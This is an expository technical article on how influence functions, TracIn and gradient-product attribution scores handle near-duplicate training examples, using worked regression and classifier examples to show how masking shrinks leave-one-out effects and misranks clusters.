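# Why gradient-based influence estimates can miss training examples that have near-duplicates

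## Background: how the effect of a training example is measured

Training data attribution traces a machine-learning model's behaviour back to its training examples. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev et al., 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a training set and one output of the trained model, and scores each training example by its importance to that output. Engineers use these scores to find mislabelled or maliciously planted examples, explain particular errors, and choose data for the next training run. Some researchers also hope to use them to pay the people whose data was used.

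Large training sets contain copies of the same article from many websites, and many articles that state the same fact. Most attribution methods score examples one at a time, so the scores are hard to interpret when the model has learned the same thing from several examples.

### Losses, targets and removals

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which form a vector $\theta$. A training example $z$ is usually an input together with the answer the model ought to give, such as a photograph and its label. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on $z$: close to zero for a confident right answer, large for a confident wrong one. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that make the total loss over all $n$ examples as small as possible:

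$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta).$$

Nearly every formula below uses the gradient or the Hessian. The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss on $z$ changes as that parameter increases. It points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and it describes the loss's curvature. A small move away from $\hat\theta$ raises the total loss a lot in a direction of high curvature and hardly at all in a flat direction.

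The target function $f(\theta)$ is the output to be explained. It is usually the loss on one test example, but it can also be the average loss over many test examples or the probability of a particular answer, as long as $f$ changes smoothly with the parameters.

The most direct way to find out what an example did is to train again without it. Write $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters that result from training on everything except $z$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ is

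$$E(z)=f(\hat\theta_{-z})-f(\hat\theta).$$

When $f$ is a test loss, a positive value means that the model does worse on the test example without $z$, so $z$ had helped. Every score below follows this convention, in which positive means helpful. (Papers differ on this, and some formulas in the literature carry the opposite sign.)

The group effect is the same quantity for a whole set $S$ of examples that leave the training set together:

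$$E(S)=f(\hat\theta_{-S})-f(\hat\theta).$$

Under these definitions, a group's effect need not equal the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) stress in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity is a property of the approximations people use, not necessarily of the true effect.

Computing leave-one-out effects for a whole training set of $n$ examples takes $n+1$ training runs, or 50,001 for a set of 50,000 images. In practice, more are needed, because training involves random starting values and a random order of examples. Two runs on identical data therefore give somewhat different models, and that variation can hide the effect of one example. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), Hammoudeh and Lowd say that estimating a single effect to within $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$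 runs. This is why researchers are interested in estimates that need no retraining.

### The influence function

The best known of these estimates comes from robust statistics, where statisticians used it to study how single observations distort a fitted model. Koh and Liang adapted it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The method finds the rate at which the target changes when an example's weight changes by a tiny amount, then extrapolates to estimate the effect of removing the example entirely.

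First, give $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the training objective:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta).$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ this is the original model. At $\varepsilon=-1$ the extra term cancels the one that $z$ already contributes, and $z$ is gone. (Many papers average the loss instead of summing it. Removal is then $\varepsilon=-1/n$, and a factor of $1/n$ appears in the result, which comes out the same.)

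Second, find how the optimum moves. At a minimum the gradient of the objective is zero, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\varepsilon))=0.$$

Differentiating this condition with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

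Multiplying the negative gradient of the loss on $z$ by the inverse Hessian estimates how the extra weight changes the parameters. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the other examples' "resistance". The parameters move little in directions where the loss on the rest of the data curves sharply.

Third, apply the chain rule to the target. Its rate of change is $\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top d\hat\theta/d\varepsilon$, and since removal means $\varepsilon=-1$, the minus sign disappears. The influence function, as an estimate of the leave-one-out effect, is

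$$I(z)=\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\;\approx\;E(z).$$

As a toy example, suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, fitted to the five values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 4, and the loss on a test value of 10 is 18. Removing the training value 10 lowers the mean to 2.5 and raises the test loss to 28.125, so the leave-one-out effect is 10.125. In the influence function, both gradients equal $4-10=-6$ and the Hessian is 5 (1 from each example), so the score is $36/5=7.2$. The score has the right sign but is too small because the derivation makes two straight-line approximations. The first predicts that the mean moves by 1.2, when it actually moves by 1.5, and the second replaces the test loss with its tangent, when the loss curves upward away from it.

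The derivation needs a loss that is twice differentiable, parameters at a true minimum, and a Hessian that has an inverse. Koh and Liang meet these conditions by assuming a strictly convex total loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Ordinary regression with some regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) satisfies this assumption, but neural networks usually do not. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues point out in *Under the Influence* (2026) that neural networks' loss surfaces have flat and downward-curving directions, and that engineers seldom train them all the way to a minimum. The usual fix, which Zhu and Cangelosi describe in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), is to replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation with no downward curvature, and add a small multiple of the identity matrix, called damping, so that an inverse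 exists. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work which found that such fixes move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect it is supposed to approximate.

The effect of these violations depends on the model. For logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang compared predicted with actual changes for the 500 most influential training images and found a close match. For a small convolutional network that had not converged, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. The second test was fairly favourable because the network had only 2,616 parameters and retraining started from the trained model instead of from scratch. Hammoudeh and Lowd review later experiments in which changes to a network's depth, width, starting values and regularisation made the estimates less accurate.

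The Hessian can also be too large to store, let alone invert. For a network with a hundred million parameters, it has $10^{16}$ entries. Two approximations are common in the literature. EK-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer separately using two much smaller matrices, then corrects the strength of the curvature along each of the resulting directions. TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, replaces the network with a linear approximation, compresses the gradients by random projection, and applies a leave-one-out formula already known for logistic regression. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that most of TRAK's error comes from the linear approximation and the projection, and very little from the leave-one-out step.

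### TracIn and the gradient products

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu et al., 2020) introduced TracIn, which measures an example's influence without changing the training set. It adds up how much the test loss fell at the training steps that used the example.

Consider training that uses one example per step. At step $t$ the optimiser takes the example $z_t$ and moves the parameters a short way against its gradient, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\nabla L(z_t,\theta_t)$, where $\eta_t$ is the step size. For a short step, the change in the target is close to its gradient times the displacement:

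$$f(\theta_t)-f(\theta_{t+1})\approx\eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_t,\theta_t).$$

The right-hand side is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so that a step which lowers the loss on the training example also lowers it on the test example. TracIn sums this quantity over the steps that used $z$:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z)=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

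In practice, training uses batches of $b$ examples per step, and each example in the batch gets its own dot product divided by $b$. With one example per step and exact loss changes instead of the approximation, the scores of all training examples add up to the total fall in the test loss over the course of training. Leave-one-out effects need not add up to this total. The approximation seems accurate for small steps. On a digit classifier and 100 test images, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual change in loss at each step.

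Computing this sum exactly would mean replaying the entire training run. Engineers do routinely save the parameters at intervals, however, and TracInCP makes do with $k$ of these checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla f(\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i}).$$

The formula treats each example as if the optimiser had used it once between successive checkpoints, with a constant step size. Late in training the loss flattens and the gradients shrink, so late checkpoints add little to the score. In the same experiments, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full TracIn score than the final checkpoint did.

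Many people have only the final one. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, separate three situations: an analyst may be able to rerun the training algorithm, may hold the checkpoints, or may have nothing but the finished model and the data. Retraining requires the first and TracInCP the second. Somebody who downloads a published model is typically in the third, and can compute influence functions or the simplest score of all, the gradient dot product:

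$$G(z)=\nabla f(\hat\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This is TracInCP with one checkpoint and the step size dropped. It is also the influence function with the identity matrix in place of the Hessian. The gradient cosine divides out the lengths of the two gradients,

$$C(z)=\frac{\nabla f(\hat\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)}{\|\nabla f(\hat\theta)\|\,\|\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\|},$$

and so lies between $-1$ and $1$. The division stops a few examples with very large gradients, often the ones the model fits badly, from dominating every ranking.

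Leaving out the Hessian is harmless in the five-number example, where the Hessian only divides every score by 5. With many parameters, leaving it out can change the order of the examples and even the signs of their scores. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell 1s from 7s and scored the training images for a test image of a 7. Without the Hessian, every training 7 looked helpful and every training 1 looked harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images overlap to some degree. With the Hessian, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful.

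### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates are training examples so similar in input and label that a model learns much the same thing from each. A cluster is a set of near-duplicates within one training set. The definition includes the label because it affects whether examples with similar inputs are redundant. For binary logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that two examples with similar inputs provide overlapping evidence if their labels agree and complement each other if their labels differ. For example, two nearly identical photographs, one labelled "wolf" and the other "husky", show the model where the boundary between the classes is, so neither is redundant.

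Most of the proofs concern exact copies, the limiting case of near-duplicates. Exact copies have the same loss and gradient at every setting of the parameters, which simplifies the algebra. For example, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive the group effect of $c$ identical copies in linear regression and expect the result to extend, at least intuitively, to a cluster of similar samples.

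Near-duplicates differ in small ways, such as a new headline on a news story or cropped edges on a photograph. Their gradients are usually close, but how close depends on the model as well as the data, and images that look alike to a person can have different representations inside a network. In one experiment, Koh and Liang made changes to training images that were too small to see, yet the network's representation of those images moved about as far as the distance between a typical image and the centre of its class. They had chosen the changes to have a large effect, and ordinary cropping is unlikely to move the representation as much.

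Paraphrases of one fact are the loosest kind of near-duplicate, and probably the most common in the text that language models learn from. To use an example from *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), dozens of articles may mention that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw but share almost no sentences. Yu and colleagues distinguished this redundancy from duplicated text, and built training sets in which between 1 and 50 differently worded documents state each invented fact. The gradients of such documents may have little in common beyond the part that comes from the fact itself, so results about exact copies apply less reliably to paraphrases than to near-copies.

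Suppose a cluster of ten near-duplicate examples produced one prediction. If one is removed, the other nine still support the prediction, so the leave-one-out effect of that example may be small even where the group effect of all ten is large. The influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect, while TracIn and the gradient products come from a different calculation, and Pruthi and colleagues named copies as a case where the difference matters. What values do these scores give the ten examples, and could someone tell from the scores that the cluster produced the prediction?

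## Masking: why removing one of several copies changes little

To check an influence score for a cluster of near-duplicates, we need to know the cluster's true effects, so we start with those. A model with one parameter is enough to show them.

### Five copies of one point

The model predicts $y=\theta x$, and its training set consists of $c$ copies of the point $x=1$, $y=1$. Training minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large values of $\theta$:

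$$c(\theta-1)^2+\theta^2.$$

The copies pull $\theta$ towards 1, and the penalty pulls it towards 0. The derivative, $2c(\theta-1)+2\theta$, is zero at

$$\hat\theta=\frac{c}{c+1}.$$

With five copies, the model therefore predicts $5/6$, or about 0.833, at $x=1$. The target function is the prediction's shortfall from the correct answer, $f(\theta)=1-\theta$. An example was helpful if removing it increases the shortfall, so positive effects still mean helpful examples.

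Removing one copy leaves four. The parameter drops from $5/6$ to $4/5$, and the leave-one-out effect is $1/30$, or 0.033. Removing all five leaves only the penalty, so $\theta$ drops to 0 and the group effect is 0.833. That is 25 times the effect of one copy, from the removal of five times as many examples. For any number of copies, the leave-one-out effect is

$$\frac{c}{c+1}-\frac{c-1}{c}=\frac{1}{c(c+1)},$$

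while the group effect is $c/(c+1)$, which is $c^2$ times as large.

| Copies | Prediction at $x=1$ | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing all | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.033 | 0.833 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.0091 | 0.909 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 0.990 | 10,000 |

Each extra copy makes the cluster slightly more important but each single copy much less important. Adding up the leave-one-out effects still understates the cluster's contribution, because their sum is $1/(c+1)$, which also shrinks towards zero as copies accumulate. For five copies the sum is 0.167, a fifth of the cluster's actual contribution.

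Removing the five copies one at a time, and retraining after each removal, increases the shortfall by 0.033, 0.050, 0.083, 0.167 and finally 0.500. The last removal accounts for 60% of the total increase. The copies are identical, so the increases differ only because fewer copies remain each time.

The factor of 25 depends on the target as well as the data. If the target is the squared test loss $(1-\theta)^2$, removing one copy raises the loss by 0.012 and removing all five raises it by 0.972, about 80 times as much. The ratio is larger because the squared loss is nearly flat close to the right answer, which makes the effect of removing one copy relatively smaller.

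### The formula for copies in linear regression

Real training sets contain other examples besides the copies, and real models have more than one parameter. Hu and colleagues prove an exact formula for linear regression that allows for both. The formula uses leverage, which measures how strongly an example's own label affects the model's prediction for it.

Suppose the model predicts $x^\top\theta$ for an input vector $x$, and training minimises the squared errors plus a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$. Write $N=\sum_i x_ix_i^\top+\lambda I$. The best parameters then satisfy $N\hat\theta=\sum_i x_iy_i$, and the leverage of an example with input $x$ is

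$$h=x^\top N^{-1}x.$$

If the example's label rises by one unit, the prediction for that example rises by $h$. In the five-copy model $N=6$, so $h=1/6$. (Hu and colleagues work without a penalty and note that their results extend to the penalised case.)

Now let $m$ of the $c$ copies of an example $(x,y)$ leave the training set. The new parameters $\theta'$ satisfy the same equation with the removed terms subtracted from both sides:

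$$(N-m\,xx^\top)\,\theta'=\sum_i x_iy_i-m\,xy.$$

Moving the $m\,xx^\top\theta'$ term to the right and multiplying by $N^{-1}$ gives

$$\theta'=\hat\theta+m\,r'\,N^{-1}x,\qquad r'=x^\top\theta'-y,$$

where $r'$ is the new model's error at the removed point. This error is still unknown. To find it, multiply the equation by $x^\top$ and subtract $y$. With $r=x^\top\hat\theta-y$ for the original model's error, the result is $r'=r+mh\,r'$, and so

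$$r'=\frac{r}{1-mh},\qquad \theta'-\hat\theta=\frac{m\,r}{1-mh}\,N^{-1}x.$$

The number of removed copies appears twice in the last expression. In the numerator, it scales the shift proportionally, so removing twice as many copies doubles the shift. The denominator accounts for the growth in the model's error at the point as the examples that kept it small are removed. This growth is barely noticeable when only one copy is removed.

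For a target that is linear in the parameters, such as the prediction on a test input, the direction $N^{-1}x$ contributes the same factor whether one copy leaves or all of them do. It cancels from the ratio, as does $r$, provided that the effect of one copy is not exactly zero:

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all }c\text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}}=\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

With $c=5$ and $h=1/6$, the numerator is $25/6$ and the denominator is $1/6$, which gives 25 again. The errors are consistent with this result. Removing one copy raises the model's error on the point from $1/6$ to $1/5$, while removing all five raises it to 1.

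For two or more copies with nonzero leverage, the ratio always exceeds $c$, so the sum of the exact leave-one-out effects always understates the effect of removing the whole cluster. The size of the gap depends on the cluster's joint leverage $ch$, which is how much the prediction at the point rises when all $c$ labels rise by one unit together. When $ch$ is small, the rest of the data largely determine the prediction, and the ratio is only slightly above $c$. For five copies with a joint leverage of 0.1, the ratio is 5.4.

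Joint leverage stays below 1 as long as the penalty or the other examples constrain the prediction at that point, but it can come arbitrarily close. As it approaches 1, the ratio goes to infinity, as Hu and colleagues point out. In the five-copy model, replacing the penalty $\theta^2$ with $0.1\,\theta^2$ raises the cluster's effect from 0.833 to 0.980 and lowers the effect of a single copy from 0.033 to 0.0048, so the ratio climbs from 25 to 205. Masking in linear regression is therefore most severe where almost nothing except the cluster affects the prediction, which is also where the cluster's effect is largest.

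### Near-copies

Analyzing examples that are similar but not identical also requires their cross-leverage. For examples $i$ and $j$, this is $h_{ij}=x_i^\top N^{-1}x_j$, the amount by which the prediction for $i$ rises when the label of $j$ rises by one unit. For exact copies, the cross-leverage equals the leverage, because raising either copy's label has the same effect on the prediction.

When both examples leave, the new errors depend on each other:

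$$r_i'=r_i+h_{ii}r_i'+h_{ij}r_j',\qquad r_j'=r_j+h_{ij}r_i'+h_{jj}r_j'.$$

Solving the pair of equations gives

$$r_i'=\frac{(1-h_{jj})\,r_i+h_{ij}\,r_j}{(1-h_{ii})(1-h_{jj})-h_{ij}^2},$$

and the same expression with $i$ and $j$ exchanged for $r_j'$. The parameters shift by $N^{-1}(x_ir_i'+x_jr_j')$. If the cross-leverage is zero, each error reduces to its value for a single removal and the two effects simply add up. A large cross-leverage shrinks the denominator and inflates both errors. Hu and colleagues use the word amplification for the case in which a group's effect substantially exceeds the sum of its members' effects.

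To see how similar examples must be to mask one another, suppose we replace the five copies with five input vectors of length 1, all with label 1 and with the same cosine similarity between every pair. The penalty is still $\|\theta\|^2$, and the target is the shortfall at the input of the first example removed.

| Cosine similarity | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing all five | Ratio |
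|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact copies) | 0.033 | 0.833 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 0.035 | 0.832 | 23 |
| 0.9 | 0.055 | 0.821 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.179 | 0.750 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |

Masking weakens gradually as similarity falls. At a similarity of 0.9, removing one example still has only a fifteenth of the effect of removing the whole cluster. At 0.5, each example contributes a good deal that the others cannot replace. In a neural network, the relevant similarity is probably between gradients, so paraphrased documents would belong some way down this table.

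Labels don't have to match exactly either. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, study a regression line through the origin with two distant observations at the same input $a$, one with label $a$ and the other with label $a+k$. As $a$ grows with $k$ fixed, the sum of the two leave-one-out effects on the slope tends to zero, because either observation is far enough out to hold the line in place without the other. The effect of removing both tends to 1 minus the slope of the remaining data. If that slope is $-1$, dropping the pair changes the fitted slope from about 1 to $-1$.

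### Classifiers

The same thing can happen to the boundary that a classifier draws between two classes. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, illustrate this with a drawing in which each class has two points close together, marked as triangles. Removing one green triangle hardly changes the boundary or the predictions on test examples, but removing both changes the boundary completely. The same is true of the two red triangles. K and Søgaard conclude that it would be misleading to call the triangles uninfluential because removing a single one changes little. The drawing is an argument, not an experiment, but it doesn't depend on anything specific to neural networks. They make the point for convex problems, where randomness plays no part.

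The strength of the masking depends on the loss. Replacing the squared error in the five-copy model with the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\theta})$ per copy, turns it into a small classifier. With the same penalty, its probability for the right label is 0.686 with all five copies, 0.663 with four, and 0.5 with none. Removing all five copies therefore has about 8 times the effect of removing one, compared with 25 times under the squared error. The logistic loss keeps falling as confidence rises, so the fifth copy still has some effect. The formula for linear regression gets the direction right here, but it is a poor guide to the size of the ratio in a classifier.

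In neural networks, the randomness of training can easily hide an effect as small as a masked one. K and Søgaard trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 images of the digits 0 and 1 and computed leave-one-out effects under different random starting values. The effects of the same training images under two different starting values had an average correlation of 0.043. When the effects were averaged over 20 networks, the correlation between two such averages was 0.595 on this dataset but only 0.007 on a similar dataset of the letters A and B. Neither dataset had planted duplicates, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the problem masking causes.

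Duplicates would increase the number of training runs needed to detect the effect of one copy. If that effect shrinks like $1/c^2$, as in the linear example, Hammoudeh and Lowd's $1/\sigma^2$ estimate implies that the number of runs grows like $c^4$, so doubling the number of copies would require 16 times as many runs. Even retraining without the example may then show no effect that an analyst could distinguish from zero.

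### Where the term comes from

Statisticians encountered this problem long before large neural networks existed, while looking for outliers, which are observations that don't fit the pattern of the rest and might be errors. The standard method is to delete one observation at a time and measure how much the regression changes. Huang and colleagues trace masking, in which one outlier hides the effect of another, back to Hampel's work on robust statistics in 1974. They credit Belsley, Kuh and Welsch's book *Regression Diagnostics* (1980) with an early remedy, removing suspicious observations step by step instead of judging them all against the full dataset. Atkinson's paper *Masking Unmasked* (1986) first fitted small subsamples with a method that resists outliers, in order to identify possible groups of them, and then applied the single-observation measures.

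Atkinson's later lecture notes, *Regression Diagnostics and the Forward Search 1* (2009), demonstrate this with two datasets. In the first, a single observation lies far out along the horizontal axis. Its deletion residual, the scaled gap between the observation and the prediction of a model fitted to all the others, is around 4, large enough to attract attention. The second dataset has 21 observations, four of which form a cluster well off the line that the others follow. Its deletion residuals show no structure, because the four observations have pulled the fitted line towards themselves and deleting one leaves three to keep it there. A scatter plot reveals the cluster immediately, but no such plot is available for a network with millions of parameters, and Atkinson observes that these plots become harder to interpret even with several input variables.

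According to Huang and colleagues' summary, Chatterjee and Hadi (1988) and Lawrance (1995) found that the degree of masking between two observations is a function of the residuals, the leverages and the cross-leverages. The formula for removing a pair uses the same three quantities.

The term is still in use, and its definition applies well to training data. *An Adaptive, Automatic Multiple-Case Deletion Technique for Detecting Influence in Regression* (Roberts, Martin and Zheng, 2015) defines masking as when an observation's influence becomes visible only after others are deleted. In the five-copy model, a copy has an effect of 0.033 while the other four are present and 0.500 once they are gone. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) includes masking in its account of small sets of observations that overturn a regression result. One of its motivating questions is whether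 two small island nations account for the finding that rugged terrain benefits African economies.

The older literature is mostly about outliers, which an analyst wants to find because they may be wrong. The same algebra applies to near-duplicates in a training set, but these can be ordinary and correct, and they count as influential only with respect to a chosen target.

### What masking is not

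An example can have a near-zero leave-one-out effect either because it is masked or because it has no effect on the model at all. Suppose the training set of the five-copy model also contained five copies of the point $x=0$, $y=1$. Removing one copy or all five would change nothing, because the model predicts 0 at $x=0$ whatever $\theta$ is. Single removals cannot reliably distinguish such a point from a heavily masked one, so telling them apart requires removing the similar examples too.

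Cancellation is a different departure from additivity, in which removing more examples changes the target less. If we add five copies of the point $x=1$, $y=-1$ to the five original ones, the two clusters balance and $\theta$ is 0. Removing the original cluster lowers $\theta$ to $-0.833$, but removing both clusters leaves it at 0, so the group effect of ten examples is smaller than that of five of them. Hu and colleagues prove that removing two examples can have a smaller effect than removing one of them, even when the two have the largest positive leave-one-out effects in the training set. In a cluster of same-label copies, by contrast, each removal adds to the effect of the earlier ones.

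The definition of near-duplicates includes the label because an example's leave-one-out effect can stay large when its copies have conflicting labels. If five of the same ten points are labelled 1 and five are labelled $-1$, removing one labelled 1 changes $\theta$ by 0.1. If all ten are labelled 1, removing one changes $\theta$ by only 0.0091. The inputs are identical in the two training sets, so the leverage is $1/11$ in both. The eleven-fold difference comes entirely from the model's error at the removed point, which is $1/11$ when the labels agree but 1 when they conflict, because the model cannot fit both labels.

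### Three ways to miss an example

When someone complains that an attribution method misses near-duplicates, the complaint can have three meanings.

Missing an example may mean giving it a score lower than its true leave-one-out effect. This is an estimation error, and a researcher can check for it by retraining without the example. In the five-copy model, the true effect of removing one copy is 0.033, so a score of 0.033 is correct in this sense, even though it is much smaller than 0.833.

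A training example that has copies can rank below others that matter less. Suppose the model has a second input and a second parameter, with the same penalty on each parameter. The training set has five copies of the input $(1,0)$ and one example with the input $(0,1)$, all with label 1, and the test input is $(1,\,0.2)$. Removing the lone example lowers the test prediction by 0.1, three times as much as removing one of the copies. Ranking by exact leave-one-out effects therefore puts the lone example above the five copies, although the copies together contribute 0.833 to the prediction. Anyone who reads only the top of the list will get the wrong explanation of the prediction.

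Hu and colleagues prove that such reversals occur in linear regression. They consider two clusters of equal size, one with higher leverage. For some labels, each member of the lower-leverage cluster has a larger leave-one-out effect, yet removing the whole higher-leverage cluster changes the target more. In their example with clusters of two, the top-ranked pair ranks first because its residuals are large, but the high-leverage pair below it is the most influential pair in the dataset.

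Real data can produce the same failure. Huang and colleagues looked for small sets of observations whose removal would reverse the sign of a regression slope. One method they tested ranks observations by their exact leave-one-out effects. In a set of 340 house sales, removing the top 1% of that ranking did not reverse the slope of sale price against pool area, but removing a different set of three houses did. In gene-expression data from 65,539 cells, removing the top 656 did not reverse the slope, but removing a better-chosen set of 172 did. They found the successful sets by removing observations one at a time and recomputing the effects after each removal. The decisive observations were high-leverage outliers, not copies, so these cases provide little evidence about how often duplicates cause trouble. They do show that better estimates of the leave-one-out effect would not solve the ranking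 problem, since the effects used here were already exact.

The remaining meaning of "miss" is that the scores understate the effect of the group. This matters to anyone who adds up scores to decide what a publisher's articles contributed, or whether removing a set of documents would change a model's answer. The exact leave-one-out effects of the five copies sum to 0.167, but the group effect is 0.833. To sum to the group effect, each copy's score would have to be 0.167, which is five times its leave-one-out effect, so a single score per copy cannot both match the leave-one-out effect and add up to the group effect.

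## What influence functions report when copies are present

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect, which is already small for a copy. In the model with $c$ copies of the point $x=1$, $y=1$, the estimate is smaller still. The target is the shortfall $1-\theta$, whose gradient is $-1$. The loss on one copy, $(\theta-1)^2$, has the gradient $2(\hat\theta-1)=-2/(c+1)$ at the fitted value. The Hessian of the total loss, including the penalty, is $2c+2$. Each copy's score is therefore

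$$I=(-1)\cdot\frac{1}{2(c+1)}\cdot\frac{-2}{c+1}=\frac{1}{(c+1)^2}.$$

With five copies, each one scores $1/36$, or 0.028, while its true leave-one-out effect is 0.033.

In this formula, extra copies lower each copy's score in two ways. They improve the fit, which shrinks each copy's gradient roughly in proportion to $1/c$. They also add curvature to the total loss, so the Hessian, which the method divides by, grows with $c$. Each score is therefore roughly proportional to $1/c^2$, and going from 50 copies to 100 cuts it to about a quarter. The sum of the scores, $c/(c+1)^2$, also shrinks, even though the cluster's real contribution keeps growing.

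| Copies | Influence score of one copy | Leave-one-out effect | Equal share of the group effect | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.167 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.0091 | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.000098 | 0.000099 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |

If the target were the squared test loss, the scores would fall as the inverse cube of the number of copies, because the target's gradient would shrink too.

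### Do the copies split the credit?

Influence functions give identical copies equal scores, because the copies have identical gradients, but those scores don't add up to the group effect. With five copies, they add up to only a sixth of it. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) write in *Simfluence* that influence functions evenly "split the credit" among redundant examples, which wrongly suggests that the shares add up to the whole.

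In linear regression, the copy formula shows how much credit goes missing. Removing all $c$ copies shifts the parameters by $c\,r/(1-ch)$ times $N^{-1}x$, where $h$ is the leverage of one copy and $r$ is the model's error on it. The influence function predicts a shift of $r$ times $N^{-1}x$ for each copy. For a target that is linear in the parameters, this means

$$\text{score of one copy}=(1-ch)\times\text{equal share of the group effect}.$$

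The description is therefore roughly accurate when the joint leverage $ch$ is small. Suppose the penalty is $100\,\theta^2$, so that five copies raise the prediction only to 0.048. Each copy then scores 0.0091, which is 95% of its equal share. "Splitting" is an odd word for this, though, because a single copy with no duplicates would score 0.0098, hardly more. Duplicates substantially lower each copy's score only when the cluster has a large effect on the prediction, and in that case the scores miss most of that effect.

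### A unique example can outrank the whole cluster

Low scores would do little harm if they were low for every example, since many users look only at the ranking. But in the two-parameter model, exact leave-one-out effects already put a lone example above five copies, and influence scores make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the training set now has nine copies of the input $(1,0)$ and one unique example with the input $(0,1)$, all with label 1, and the target is the sum of the two parameters. (To keep positive scores helpful, the calculation uses the shortfall of this sum from 2.)

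The two parameters don't interact, so the earlier formulas apply to each separately. The nine copies bring the first parameter to 0.9, and the unique example brings the second to 0.5. Removing the cluster therefore lowers the target by 0.9, and removing the unique example lowers it by 0.5. The influence scores are $1/10^2=0.01$ for each copy and $1/2^2=0.25$ for the unique example. The unique example ranks first, with a score 25 times that of each copy, although the cluster contributes almost twice as much to the target. Even the sum of the nine copies' scores, 0.09, is well below 0.25.

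Guu and colleagues warn that 100 examples of something common and essential could all rank below one example of something unique but less important. In this model, the same thing happens with only two copies, which together account for 0.667 of the target, more than the unique example's 0.5, but score only 0.111 each.

The versions of the method that researchers apply to language models behave somewhat differently. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, adjust both gradients for curvature and then take their cosine. In the example above, this gives 0.41 for each copy and 0.91 for the unique example. The gap is much narrower because the cosine does not depend on how small the copies' gradients have become. The copies still wrongly rank below the unique example, because the curvature adjustment still shrinks gradients along the direction that nine examples share. Heavy damping also helps a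 little, bringing the ratio down from 25 towards 5. It cannot go below 5, because the unique example's gradient is five times as large as a copy's.

### Estimation error and masking

The gap between a copy's score and its equal share has two causes, and a repair for one may do nothing about the other.

One cause is that the influence function underestimates the leave-one-out effect. It divides by the Hessian of the full training set, but removing an example also removes its contribution to the Hessian. The Hessian is 12 with five copies and 10 with four. Dividing by 10 instead of 12 changes the score from $1/36$ to $1/30$, the exact leave-one-out effect. In linear regression, the score is too small by a factor of $1/(1-h)$, where $h$ is the example's leverage.

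Hu and colleagues draw attention to this omission because researchers widely regarded influence functions as accurate for linear models. They prove that the omission can make the method pick the wrong example as the most influential. In their illustration, one point gets the highest score, but removing a different point, the one with the highest leverage, changes the test prediction most.

The other cause is masking, which makes the leave-one-out effect itself smaller than an equal share of the group effect. In the running example, masking accounts for a factor of $c$ and the estimation error for a factor of $(c+1)/c$. For an example with no copies ($c=1$), these factors are 1 and 2, so the entire gap is estimation error. With 100 copies ($c=100$), they are 100 and 1.01, so nearly all of the gap is masking.

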